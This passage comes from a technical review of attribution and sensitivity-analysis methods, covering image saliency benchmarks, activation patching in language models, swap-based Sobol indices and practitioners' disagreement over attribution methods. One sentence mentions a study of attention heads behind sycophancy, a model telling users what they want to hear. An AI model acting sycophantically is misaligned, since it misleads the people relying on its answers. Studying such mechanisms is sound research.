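| RISE | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.182 | 8.4 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 5.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.127 | 0.379 | 0.230 | 0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.386 | 0.162 | 1.0 |

HSIC scored best on deletion, RISE on insertion, and the Sobol method and SmoothGrad on μFidelity, although the margins of error there are about 0.03. With 764 masks, HSIC took less than a second and still had a deletion score of 0.106.

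The comparison with the Sobol method has a weakness, because the HSIC and Sobol scores may come from different photographs. The Sobol scores for deletion and insertion match the 2021 figures to the third decimal on all four networks, although the 2021 paper describes a sample of 2,000 photographs. But the scores for Integrated Gradients and RISE changed between the two papers.

Grid size also affects the results. With HSIC on MobileNetV2, changing the grid from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 improved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened the insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340. Novello and colleagues explain that sharp maps do better on deletion, while maps that spread importance more widely, such as those of RISE, do better on insertion. The finer grid in the 2021 experiments may therefore have contributed to the Sobol method's poor insertion scores. Because the HSIC and Sobol methods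 differ in their grids, masks and sampling as well as in their measure of importance, the experiment does not show how much HSIC gained from replacing variance.

The pattern also changed on YOLOv4, a network that locates objects in photographs. HSIC had a worse deletion score (0.088 against 0.070) than Kernel SHAP, which approximates SHAP values, but a slightly better insertion score (0.658 against 0.646).

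### Sensitivity methods on handwritten digits

Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, compared several standard sensitivity analysis methods on one small network. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits with 99 per cent accuracy, then used each method to rank the 784 pixels of every test image. They judged each ranking by how accurately they could classify the digits from only the top 84 pixels, then the top 184, and so on. They repeated this with the lowest-ranked pixels, which should carry less information.

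The total index and the Morris method gave the best results, and Morris was the most accurate with only 84 pixels. The derivative-based measure ν_i and a total index estimated by FAST were both inconsistent. FAST varies each input at a different frequency and uses Fourier analysis to separate the inputs' effects. With the top 684 pixels, all the methods performed almost equally well, as expected when only 100 pixels are missing.

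These results fit the earlier theory that fine ripples distort results from squared derivatives more than those from the Morris method. But Sadeghi and Matwin chose each method's sample size by a search that traded accuracy against the number of samples. They used 50 samples for Morris, 300 for the total index and 1,000 for ν_i, so the experiment doesn't compare the methods with equal amounts of computation. They also judged a method more favourably if its maps highlighted the centre of the image, where the digits are, but a map could do this without showing which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8.

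### Whether deletion favours methods that delete

Occlusion has a built-in advantage on the word-deletion test. It ranks words by how much the score drops when each is removed alone, so the first word deleted under its ranking is the one whose removal lowers the score most. Other rankings can do better only at later steps, because removing one word changes the effect of removing the next.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the choice of replacement value favours some methods even when the model is linear. For f = 3x_1 + x_2 at the point (1, 5), replacing x_1 with zero lowers the output by 3, and replacing x_2 with zero lowers it by 5. Gradient times input gives these same scores, so its ranking is the best possible for this replacement value. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE produce the same ranking.

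If the test instead adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to each input, the expected changes are 1.5 and 0.5, which depend only on the weights. Picard and colleagues conclude that saliency maps and SmoothGrad, which rank by weight, are then optimal. In their proof, they overlook that this noise raises the output when a weight is positive, so the lowest deletion score comes from the reverse order. Their main point still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights, not on the input values.

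Some of the results for real networks fit this analysis. In the 2021 experiments, which used a fixed replacement value, gradient times input beat saliency maps on all four networks, and Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on all four. In Novello and colleagues' results, gradient times input also beat saliency maps on all four networks, but Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad on only two. Using the same kind of replacement as the test does not guarantee success either, as occlusion's scores on images show.

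Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier, using over 2,000 photographs and replacing pixels with noise, constant colours, local averages and other substitutes. The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the substitute, and rankings were similarly unstable for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. The insertion ranking on ResNet50 was steadier, but about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this did not make the ranking stable.

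A good replacement should remove information without making the image unnatural, and none of the existing ones did both. The networks confidently assigned a class to most images made entirely of the replacement, so the replacement was not neutral. Filling the gap with a generative model can restore the evidence that was removed. For example, if a classifier relies on snow to recognise a husky, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This gave a better compromise between removing information and keeping the image natural, but each network needs its own image.

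Whether it is a flaw for an attribution method and its deletion test to share a perturbation depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to know which regions lower the score when painted grey, a method that paints regions grey measures the right thing, and a deletion test with the same grey is a fair check. The result is misleading if presented as a ranking of what the network uses in ordinary photographs.

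*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which studies networks whose raw outputs need decoding into a final prediction, also found that deletion did not always favour the maps made for the decoded prediction. It notes that only independent ground truth, not this disagreement alone, could show that the deletion test is wrong. It also describes a mechanical problem with tied scores. In some maps, between 6 and 50 per cent of the pixels score exactly zero, and once the test has removed all the others, the software's tie-breaking method determines the order in which these are removed.

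### Retests on newer models

Many newer image networks tolerate missing patches well, which creates a further problem for these tests. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) tested 14 attribution methods on 10 architectures, including many variants of the vision transformer. Faithfulness Correlation, which resembles μFidelity, was indistinguishable from noise for every combination of network and method where they could compute it. They attribute this to the networks' robustness to masking. The same robustness could also weaken methods such as Sobol and HSIC, which rely on the output changing when patches are hidden.

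They also found that the same blob, placed at the centre of every image, achieved almost perfect pointing-game scores on photographs of large, centred objects. The test is more informative on datasets such as COCO, where pointing to the centre usually fails.

HSIC is still a common baseline. *Less is More* (2025) searches for a small set of decisive regions. It reports a deletion score of 0.087 and an insertion score of 0.445 for HSIC, and improvements on these of 34.5 and 47.0 per cent for its own method. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a model to produce attribution maps for a vision transformer. It includes other metrics and a segmentation benchmark to show that its gains are not just artefacts of its training objective. This precaution is sensible because any method trained on something close to the test can score well without ranking the regions correctly.

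*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used RISE maps of six large vision models to score where people clicked on images, then repeated the analysis with HSIC. The highest point of the HSIC map usually fell in a region that RISE also scored highly. Both methods ranked the six models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.71, but with so few models this could have arisen by chance (p = 0.11). RISE and HSIC both hide random patches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods.

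For language models, *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) provides software that applies both the Sobol method and occlusion to models such as Llama 3.1 8B, and includes insertion and deletion as its two tests of accuracy. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses insertion and deletion to compare attribution methods on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons about images and text. It keeps the model's response fixed while removing or restoring parts of the input, so that every method explains the same answer. None of the existing methods it lists for comparison uses Sobol indices or HSIC.

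A good deletion score also does not guarantee that a map is useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a thesis that includes the Sobol method, reports that attribution maps helped users find biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. One explanation Fel considers is that a map shows which parts of the input influenced the network's output, but not which features the network detected there.

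## Experiments on components inside language models

A language model's output also depends on its internal activations, so researchers can treat its components as inputs and study which ones matter. Most language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Every component adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream, which later components take as input. Researchers often measure the output as a logit difference, the model's score for the correct next token minus its score for a wrong one.

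The activations of a language model's components can't vary freely the way a simulator's parameters can. The text determines every activation, and changing one component's activation changes those of later components.

### Patching one component at a time

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on a prompt about Barcelona, for example, but replaces one component's activation with the one it had on a prompt about Beijing. If a is the original activation and a′ the replacement, the component's effect is

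Effect = Y(a replaced by a′) − Y(a)

where Y is the output of interest. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros as a′. Both are one-at-a-time perturbations, like occluding one patch of a photograph. Averaging over many prompts makes the result less local, but two components still never change together.

Each component needs its own model run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, because each neuron counts separately at each token. Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

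Effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂Y/∂a

This resembles gradient times input, with the other prompt's activation as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component.

Saturation also makes this approximation inaccurate. When an attention head divides its attention between two tokens, its weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the difference between their attention scores. If patching moves z from 8 to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at 8 gives an estimate of only 0.003. Estimates can also be far too small when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Kramár and colleagues' improved version, AtP*, recalculates the attention weights exactly before applying the gradient, and repeats the calculation with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero.

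In tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important heads and neurons with fewer model runs than the alternatives, and AtP* improved on it. Attribution patching is less certain to work for whole layers, because replacing a layer's output is a larger and less linear change.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to the curvature of the rest of the network. The leading error is ½δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of Y. Correcting for the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function made the estimates worse. Adding the full quadratic term in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patch a small sample of components exactly and use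 the median error to correct the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the results of activation patching, which measure each component's effect separately. Patching components i and j together adds a cross term, δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, that is absent when either is patched alone. Zhang and Wang do not measure these terms because their number grows quadratically with the number of components.

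### Components that replace one another

If either of two attention heads is enough to produce the right answer, ablating them one at a time gives both a score of zero, because the whole effect is an interaction between them. Occlusion gives the two eyes in the earlier face example scores of zero for the same reason.

Trained models contain redundant components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, predicts the final name in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary." They attributed most of this behavior to 26 attention heads, including "name movers" that copy "Mary" to the output. When they disabled the name movers, other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. The model could also still do the task when they disabled any single MLP layer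 after the first, but not when they disabled all of those layers together. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, because small losses from each layer could add up to a failure.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for an ablated layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, measured with all other layers held fixed, to its effect when later layers could respond. The second effect was usually smaller, whereas it would have been at least as large as the first if damage simply spread through the network. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost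 score, so a single ablation there would show less than a third of the layer's direct contribution.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues found similar backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

Some compensation occurs without a backup component. Transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the output, so removing a large vector can amplify everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of a small model, where only this rescaling could compensate for the head's removal. On the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, replacing its output with another activation shrank the divisor in 91 per cent of cases,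 and replacing it with zeros shrank the divisor in every case. The choice of replacement therefore affects how much the network compensates.

Redundancy also varies between tasks. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated pairs of heads involved in one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found three heads that could substitute for one another and three others that worked together. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the main circuit for distinguishing animate from inanimate things in four models, then searched for a backup and found almost nothing. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes different sets of components that can do the same job. When such sets exist, a ranking may reflect which one the search happened to find.

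Patching random groups of components can reveal redundancy. Kramár and colleagues compare the average change in output when a group includes a given component with the average when it does not. If each of two interchangeable heads is in half of the groups, this method gives each head half of their joint effect. As the groups get smaller, the estimate approaches zero, which is the effect of patching either head alone. They treat the difference between the group estimate and the single-patch effect as bias because they want to estimate single-component effects, but an analyst looking for redundancy would want to keep it.

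### The Interchange-Sobol study

In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) applied the usual estimator of the total index to whole attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, which has 24 such layers, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 56. The tasks were recalling facts, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, and continuing repeated sequences.

Each task had 500 matched pairs of prompts. For each prompt, Guo and colleagues chose a donor from its ten nearest neighbours, judged by the logit difference and by how much each layer contributed directly to the output. They then replaced one layer's output at the last token, either with the donor's (a swap) or with zeros. With Y as the logit difference, the indices for layer g are

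ST_swap(g) = E[(Y − Y_swap,g)²] / (2 Var(Y))

ST_zero(g) = E[(Y − Y_zero,g)²] / (2 Var(Y))

δ(g) = ST_swap(g) − ST_zero(g)

A positive δ means that the wrong vector does more damage than no vector. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the layer carries task-specific content. They interpret a negative δ as a sign that later computation depends more on the layer's presence than on its particular content.

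In one example, the prompt was "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and the donor was a sentence about the Cologne Carnival. Swapping the output of the first MLP layer in GPT-2 small moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the predicted tokens. Standard scores had ranked this layer much lower for factual recall:

| Score | Rank of the first MLP layer among 24 |
|---|---|
| Direct effect on the output | 11 |
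| Zero ablation | 9 |
| AtP* | 13 |
| Swap index | 1 |

The layer's swap index was 0.181 and its zero index was 0.078, so δ was 0.103. The layer ranked first with three random seeds, each time with an index at least three times the runner-up's. On the sentences about two names, its δ was −0.122, and attention layer 9 (counting from 0) had the largest δ, 0.446. In Qwen, the first attention layer had the largest swap index for factual recall, but its δ was strongly negative, while the first MLP layer's δ was still positive.

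To find out what the swapped vectors carry, Guo and colleagues varied the donor's subject ("Yahoo! Tech") and relation ("is owned by") separately, with 141 pairs in each condition. The swap indices for GPT-2 small were:

| Donor | First MLP layer | Attention layer 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject and relation | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Same relation, different subject | 0.081 | 0.067 |
| Same subject, different relation | 0.172 | 0.014 |

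If the subject and relation contribute separately, subtraction gives each one's share. For the first MLP layer, the relation accounts for 0.214 − 0.081 = 0.133 and the subject for 0.042. For attention layer 9, the subject accounts for 0.053 and the relation for nothing. The attention result agrees with earlier work, which found that late attention layers retrieve facts about a subject.

The MLP swap may mainly replace the representation of the last word, which would be a simpler explanation of the result than the transport of a relation. Prompts with different relations often end in different words, such as "by" and "in", and at the last token the first MLP layer receives only that token and what one attention layer has added to it. Using donors with a different relation but the same last word would test this explanation.

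### What the swap index measures

Once the changes are squared, the first MLP layer ranks first under zero ablation too, so its rise from ninth to first does not come from replacing deletion with swapping. Its zero index is 0.078. No other layer's zero index can exceed 0.067, because for factual recall no layer has a δ below −0.007 and no other layer's swap index exceeds about 0.060, a third of 0.181. The first MLP layer also ranks first when the replacement is the layer's average output, with an index of 0.103 against 0.027 for the runner-up.

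The zero-ablation ranking that placed the layer ninth must therefore summarise the changes differently. In a later test, Guo and colleagues rank layers under zero ablation by the mean drop in the logit difference. Rises and falls cancel in this mean, as signed slopes do in the Morris method. Squaring the changes prevents this but gives great weight to prompts with large changes. The layer's swap index was 0.93 for one relation, but it exceeded 0.10 for only 11 of the 22 relations.

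The sign of δ also needs careful interpretation. Suppose that a layer affects the output linearly, with a part that varies between prompts and has variance C, and a constant part whose square is N. Guo and colleagues show that, apart from error terms,

ST_swap = C / Var(Y)

ST_zero = (C + N) / (2 Var(Y))

As in permutation importance, the swap doubles the variance. If N is zero, the swap index is twice the zero index even though wrong content does no special harm. The reported ratio for the first MLP layer is 2.31, not far above 2. Replacing the layer's output with its average gives an index of C / (2 Var(Y)) in the same model, which is below the swap index for every layer whose output varies. Guo and colleagues also found a positive difference in this comparison and took it as support, but a linear model predicts one whatever the layer's role.

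δ can even change sign when the function stays the same. Let Y = h + b, where h has mean 0 and variance 1, and b is 3. The swap index of h is 1 and its zero index is 0.5, so δ is +0.5. Now move the constant into h, so that h has mean 3 and b is 0. Every output is the same as before and the swap index is still 1, but the zero index rises to (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and δ falls to −4. Zero is not a draw from the distribution of h, so the zero index is not a share of variance and can exceed 1 even when calculated perfectly.

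The swap index is not a true total index either, because activations depend on one another. The last token and the output of the first attention layer completely determine what the first MLP layer produces. Conditional replacement given both would put back the same vector, for an index of zero. A matched donor is not an independent draw, but in practice the swap behaved much like marginal replacement. Different sources for the replacement vector gave these indices for the first MLP layer:

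| Replacement | Swap index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched factual prompt | 0.181 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Random factual prompt | 0.202 | 0.16 to 0.25 |
| Sentence about two names | 0.196 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| Random noise | 0.101 | 0.07 to 0.13 |

The high index therefore does not depend on the matching rule. But a vector from an unrelated task did as much damage as one from another factual prompt, so the index alone does not show that the donor's facts caused it.

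Guo and colleagues bound the distance between their index and an ideal one in which every layer's output varies independently:

|ST_swap − ST_ideal| ≤ (16B ε_int + 3 ε_dep) / v_0

Here B is the largest possible size of the output, and v_0 is a lower limit on its variance in the ideal setting. ε_int measures how far a real swap differs from the intended replacement, and ε_dep measures how far the layers' outputs are from independent. Closer matching can reduce ε_int but not ε_dep. The bound held in all 16 usable settings of a simulation with two components, where both errors could be calculated. Nobody has measured these errors in a language model. The bound is also loose. With B = 10 and v_0 = 4, an ε_int of 0.025 is enough by itself to allow an error of 1, the whole range of the ideal index.

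Another experiment by Guo and colleagues suggests that the gap is large for the first MLP layer. The simulation's ideal calculation replaces one component while the other keeps its value, but in a language model, later layers respond to the swap. When they held the late layers at their original values, the mean squared effect of swapping the first MLP layer fell by 82 per cent. This is good evidence that late layers process the signal, but it also means an index calculated with those layers held fixed would be far below 0.181.

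Because the ideal index cannot exceed 1, Guo and colleagues treat any estimate above 1 as a warning and do not interpret that layer. In GPT-2 small, the warning appeared in 3 of 72 combinations of layer and task, all involving the first attention or MLP layer. In one of these cases, a swap on a repeated sequence moved the correct word from first to 3,408th place. But an index below 1 is not evidence that the swap was valid. For factual recall, donors from an unrelated task did not trigger the warning, and Guo and colleagues say it detects only some gross violations.

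They also tested whether the rankings were useful. They kept the highest-ranked layers of GPT-2 small, set the other layers' outputs to zero at the last token, and measured how often the model still scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one. The unaltered model did so 91.2 per cent of the time.

| Layers kept | Accuracy, swap ranking | Accuracy, zero ranking | Logit difference kept, swap | Logit difference kept, zero |
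|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.0% | 57.4% | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 78.0% | 50.2% | 44.9% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 81.4% | 76.4% | 63.6% |

The swap ranking was clearly better when two layers were kept, but its advantage in accuracy disappeared with four and eight. The zero ranking here used the mean drop, so the test does not separate the effect of swapping from that of squaring. Under the swap ranking, keeping four layers preserved less of the logit difference than keeping two. In a model without interactions, this could happen only if the added layers worked against the correct answer. Guo and colleagues equate this masking with deleting the layers' parameters, but deletion would remove the layers at every token, not just the last.

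### Tokens as inputs

Users who can only send text to a model and read its answers have no access to its components, but they can change the prompt. Because the model may answer the same prompt differently by chance, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares distributions of answers. Its method replaces one token with another that is close to it in a numerical representation of meaning. It then samples many answers to the original and altered prompts and converts each answer into a vector representing its meaning. The score is the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between answers to different prompts, minus the average distance within each of the two sets. A permutation-style comparison checks whether the change is larger than the model's ordinary random variation.

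In one of their examples, a request for legal advice, the answer is sensitive to a person's name, which should be irrelevant. The evidence consists of such examples and checks on the method's settings, and doesn't include a comparison with known importance. Because the method changes one token at a time, it can miss a fact that the prompt states twice. A token whose neighbours are close synonyms may also score low even if the answer depends on its meaning.

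Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measure joint effects directly. Let v(S) be the log-odds of the correct answer when only the words in S are visible. The interaction of a set S is

I_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |S′|) v(S′), summed over all subsets S′ of S

The interaction between "green" and "hand" is v(both) − v("green") − v("hand") + v(neither), where v is the model's output when only the words in parentheses are left unmasked. It measures what the phrase "green hand", meaning a beginner, adds beyond its separate words. The interactions of all sets of words, plus the output with every word masked, add up exactly to the model's output on the unmasked input.

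Qin and colleagues made small changes to the format of multiple-choice questions, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers", and compared the interactions before and after. When the model's answer changed, about half of the large interactions reversed sign. In the cases examined where the answer stayed the same, 60 to 80 per cent of them still reversed sign or at least doubled or halved. Across 50 open models, sensitivity tended to be lower in larger models, in models fine-tuned on instructions, and when prompts included worked examples. It also tended to be lower in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, than in models that use only some. These factors mainly stabilised interactions among small numbers of words.

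Interactions among many words were the least stable, but this may be partly due to the formula. An interaction of k words combines 2^k outputs. If changing the format shifts each output by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, the resulting shift has a standard deviation of 0.2 for a two-word interaction and 1.6 for an eight-word interaction. The sensitivity score also divides each change by the average size of the interaction before and after, so any interaction that reverses sign scores exactly 2, whether it was large or only just above the threshold for inclusion.

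The calculation is practical only for short inputs. One of Qin and colleagues' questions has 13 words, counting the options, and needs 8,192 masked versions, while a 100-word input would need about 10^30. They found that the largest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions reproduced the outputs closely, but they calculated all the interactions first, so this sparsity saved no model runs. A method for long prompts would have to find the few large interactions from a small sample of masks. Considering only single words and pairs would leave 5,050 effects to estimate for a 100-word input, but would miss the effect of a phrase such as "waste of time" if it required all three words.

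## How published studies produce and check importance rankings

Nobody knows the correct ranking for most published importance rankings, so readers can only check the method. Saltelli and colleagues checked the methods of 280 papers on sensitivity analysis. They searched journal articles from 2012 to 2017 and started with the twenty most cited in each of 19 subject areas, from medicine to materials science. Of the papers they kept, 41 per cent used a global method and 34 per cent varied one input at a time. The other 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis at all. Only 7 per cent used a clearly linear model, the one case in which the reviewers accept varying one input at a time.

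They conclude that 42 per cent of the papers failed to explore the input space properly. This is close to the 34 per cent above plus the 7 per cent that varied one input at a time to measure the overall uncertainty of the output. Elsewhere they give a range from just over 20 per cent, which assumes that every model of unclear form was linear, to 65 per cent. Practice also varied by field, with more than 70 per cent of papers in immunology and microbiology using global methods, compared with about 10 per cent in pharmacology and toxicology.

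In medicine and economics, researchers often varied all the inputs together to show how uncertain the output was, but then ranked the inputs by changing one at a time. They could have made a rough global ranking without running the model again, by plotting the output against each input in a scatterplot. Saltelli and colleagues suspect that weak designs persist because researchers copy the methods of highly cited papers in their own field.

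The review assessed study designs without rerunning any models, so it cannot show how many of the rankings were wrong, and its sample ends in 2017. *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings* (2025) compared various global methods on three simulators. The methods mostly ranked the inputs alike, as measured by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The paper identifies the choice of parameter ranges as critical for every method. All the methods use the same ranges, so agreement between them cannot reveal a badly chosen one.

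### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted different top inputs, a different order or opposite signs as disagreement. All but one said the scores themselves are not comparable across methods.

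Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k inputs that two methods share, and rank agreement counts only the shared inputs in the same position. If one method ranks income, age and debt in that order, and another ranks age, income and debt, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 1/3. Other measures compare signs or the order of all the inputs.

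They compared six methods on two tabular datasets, news articles and photographs. The methods included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of one input. Agreement varied enormously:

| Data | Methods compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | LIME with the others | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles | Kernel SHAP with the others | 0.2 to 0.4 |
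| Photographs, scored by segment | LIME with Kernel SHAP | 0.90 |
| Photographs, scored by pixel | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.001 |

The other measures are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five inputs on a tabular dataset about criminal defendants, which has only seven inputs. Any two sets of five from seven share at least three members, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6. Two random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement and 0.14 on rank agreement. On the news articles, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, but that can still be better than chance, because random rankings of a typical 44-word text would average about 0.02.

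Theory predicts much of the disagreement found on tabular data. Raw gradients and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions, as in the example of the two investments, so both rankings can be correct. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods rest on different assumptions.

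Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may fail in different ways as models become more complex, but their results cannot distinguish such failures from differences in what the methods measure. Disagreement can also arise within one method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies how the choice of perturbation changes explanations of a network that detects floods in radar images. It also warns that methods can agree closely and all be wrong.

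### How practitioners choose

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7 per cent of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model relies on something unexpected.

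The paper's best-known figure is that 86 per cent of practitioners (12 of 14) either used arbitrary rules of thumb to resolve disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. Even if these 14 were a random sample of practitioners, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 60 to 96 per cent.

A later survey, reported in *Position* (2026), found a similar lack of standards. Feature attribution was the most popular kind of explanation, used by 71 per cent of respondents, who named 16 techniques. To evaluate explanations, 44 per cent compared them with expert knowledge, 35 per cent used quantitative metrics and 12 per cent ran user studies. Among practitioners, 44 per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality. These percentages are consistent with a sample as small as 34 people, and according to *Position*, people who find explanations useful may have been more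 likely to respond.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on tabular data and found that no method was best in every setting. It warns against choosing a method by reputation, which many participants in Krishna and colleagues' study did.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A single attribution method with fixed settings can still give different rankings when a model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 50 models trained on a standard breast cancer dataset. Published studies had treated the order of some closely related inputs, such as the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, as stable. For pairs with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, the order flipped 28 to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random ordering. Each ranking correctly described its own model, but the order of these inputs depended on chance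 in training and so could not be reported as a fact about cancer.

*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how correlated inputs can swap importance ranks in boosted decision trees. Each split uses one input from a correlated group, and tiny numerical differences determine which one. Changing the random seed, learning rate or tree depth can therefore change the inputs' ranks while barely affecting accuracy. The paper proposes training many varied models and averaging their SHAP values, but the average no longer describes the particular model in use.

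*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to different types of model and finds that their attributions can disagree even when their predictions are the same.

### A first-order index larger than the total index

In *The Token Efficiency Index*, Wong, Das and Dhami (2026) propose a score from 0 to 100 for how efficiently an organisation spends money on language models. The score combines three metrics: how much stored text the organisation reuses, how often it reuses each piece it pays to store, and how much it relies on expensive models. They calculated the score for 39 organisations, then used first-order and total indices to find which metrics affect it most.

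The second metric, the cache amortization ratio, had a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48. An exact total index cannot be smaller than the first-order index when the inputs are independent. Wong and colleagues attribute this result to a correlation of −0.30 with the first metric, the cache hit rate, and advise readers to treat the indices as approximate.

Correlation between the inputs does not fit the calculation the study describes, although it can produce such a result in other calculations. The study's estimator draws each metric separately from its own distribution, so the metrics are independent in the runs used to compute the indices, even if they are correlated in the data. The correlation also has the wrong sign to explain the result, because a negative correlation between two metrics that both raise a score usually lowers their first-order indices.

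Estimation error is a more likely cause, and another reported index supports this. If the amortization ratio alone explained 69 per cent of the variance, no other metric could have a total index above 0.31, but the cache hit rate has one of 0.41. The 0.69 is therefore probably too high. Repeating the calculation with a much larger sample would test this, because sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, whereas an effect of dependence does not.

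Because the metrics are correlated, drawing them independently produces combinations that real organisations may rarely have, so even exact indices would describe a partly artificial population. The conclusion that all three metrics affect the score is fairly safe, since the smallest total index is 0.26, but the order of the top two, at 0.48 and 0.41, is less certain.

### Sampling error and noise thresholds

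The error in an estimated index usually shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Analysts often measure this error by bootstrapping. They draw runs at random from the ones they have, allowing repeats, recalculate the index, and do this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form a confidence interval. The same resamples can test a ranking. If two inputs swap places in a third of them, there is not enough data to establish which ranks higher.

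To check convergence, researchers take more samples until the scores stop changing. Krishna and colleagues did this before comparing methods, and they calculated exact Shapley values for the dataset with seven inputs. Sampling error therefore probably explains little of the disagreement they found between the methods.

Another problem is that when a study ranks thousands of inputs, some unimportant ones will score well by chance. In *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, Portone, Debusschere and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with neural networks that run on analog hardware. The hardware stores each weight as an electrical conductance, which it can set only approximately. Setting a weight more precisely takes more energy, so engineers want to know which weights need the extra precision.

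One of Portone and colleagues' networks has 10,696 weights and detects bright spots in small satellite images. The output they analyzed was the network's average estimate of the spots' brightness over 5,000 test images. The usual estimator would need more than 10 million runs for 1,000 sample points, and it requires control over each conductance, which the hardware does not allow. They instead simulated 50,000 networks with random errors in all the weights. For each weight, they sorted the same 50,000 runs into 50 bins by that weight's value, calculated the output variance in each bin, and averaged these variances. The first-order index is 1 minus the ratio of this average to the total variance.

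A weight with no effect will still get a small positive or negative estimate. A true index cannot be negative, so the negative estimates show how large the noise is. Portone and colleagues mirror them around zero, calculate the standard deviation σ of the result, and discard every index below 4σ. They tested this rule on a function with 1,000 inputs whose true first-order indices sum to 0.35:

| Runs | Sum after discarding only negative estimates | Sum after discarding estimates below 4σ |
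|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.37 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
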